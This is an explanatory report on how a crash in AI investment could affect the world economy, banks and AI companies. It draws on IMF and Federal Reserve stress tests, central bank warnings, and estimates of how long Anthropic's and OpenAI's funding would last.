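In the worst scenario the IMF modelled in October 2026, AI disappoints or earns far less than investors expect, US investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) reports that output in 2028 would be 1.1% below the IMF's forecast for the world and 1.8% below it for the United States. If the American shortfall came in a single year, growth would drop from 2.3% to about 0.5%, which is close to a recession but much milder than the 2008 crisis. According to 凤凰网, the IMF stressed that the scenario is not a forecast and did not say how likely it was.

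Tests of banks use harsher assumptions.

| Test | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | energy prices, inflation and bond yields rise, and AI shares fall | banks with 22% of the world's bank assets end up below their capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | shares fall by half, house prices by a third, and unemployment reaches 10% | 22 large banks lose about $550 billion, but all stay above the minimum |

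The Federal Reserve's result is reassuring because its hypothetical recession is as bad as the one in 2008. But the test covers only large American banks, and many of the lenders most exposed to AI are private credit funds and insurers. The IMF's test combines several shocks, so it can't show how much of the damage would come from AI.

The Bank of England and the ECB focus more on what could trigger a fall. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in November that AI threatens financial stability if profits arrive late, even though AI investment is helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB's worries include competition from cheaper AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

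### The case for limited damage

Optimists point out that the largest borrowers are unusually rich. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer of the rating agency Moody's, said in October that the large cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said AI could cause problems in the short term but expected it to raise the economy's capacity in the long run. Household finances are also stronger than before 2008. The IMF found that households' debts have become less of a burden in recent years while their wealth has grown.

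Technology companies' borrowing and swings in AI shares have had little effect on other markets so far. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that investors had absorbed the technology companies' euro bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on other companies' borrowing. She added that this borrowing was at an early stage and that its later effects were uncertain. The Bank of England found that this autumn's swings in AI shares had spread little to other markets.

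The amounts at stake also support the optimists' view. If lenders lost half of the $650 billion in the 14 deals that the IMF examined, the loss would equal about 1% of US output. In April 2009 the IMF expected losses of $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities, nearly a fifth of US output at the time. But the 14 deals are only part of the total. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports a Bank of England figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued this year, so the comparison will be less reassuring if the boom lasts several more years.

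A crash would also bring some relief to businesses that compete with data centres for electricity, memory chips and loans, because all three would become cheaper.

Governments and central banks have less room to help than they had in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. Oil is expensive because of the war in the Middle East, and the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% this year. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in November that central banks would have to take an AI slowdown into account in "the fight against stubborn inflation". Weaker spending would bring inflation down, so central banks could probably still cut rates, but perhaps later and by less than in 2001.

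### Which AI companies could carry on

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay for AI research with profits from their other businesses. They would probably build fewer data centres, since their shareholders would object to spending more on unwanted capacity.

Anthropic raised its money before any crash, and it has roughly $250 billion. If a crash cut its revenue by 30% from the third-quarter pace, to about $48 billion a year, and it stayed there, the money would last until about the end of 2029. This assumes that its costs other than compute stay at about $23 billion a year and that it pays for all the compute it has promised to buy. It could make the money last longer by leaving the SpaceXAI contract, but it would still have to grow or renegotiate eventually.

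OpenAI depends much more on new funding. It was still making heavy losses at the start of 2026, and its present revenue could not pay for the compute it plans to use. Nvidia has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and provide another $105 billion towards a data centre, according to *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026). But a crash would cut Nvidia's chip sales and make this support less certain. OpenAI would probably have to shrink its plans, and might have to accept money from a richer company on poor terms.

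Companies that borrow to build data centres and rent out GPUs would suffer first. 凤凰网 reports that even in October's milder fall, the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies lost value and two Australian data centre firms put off selling shares. Start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money would follow, and their suppliers would lose those sales.

A crash would slow AI development but not stop it. The installed chips would keep running, whoever owned them, and lower rents for them would let companies with cash do more research for the same money. The crash would harm work on new models more than existing products, because that work takes up most of Anthropic's compute and brings in no revenue until a model is ready to sell.
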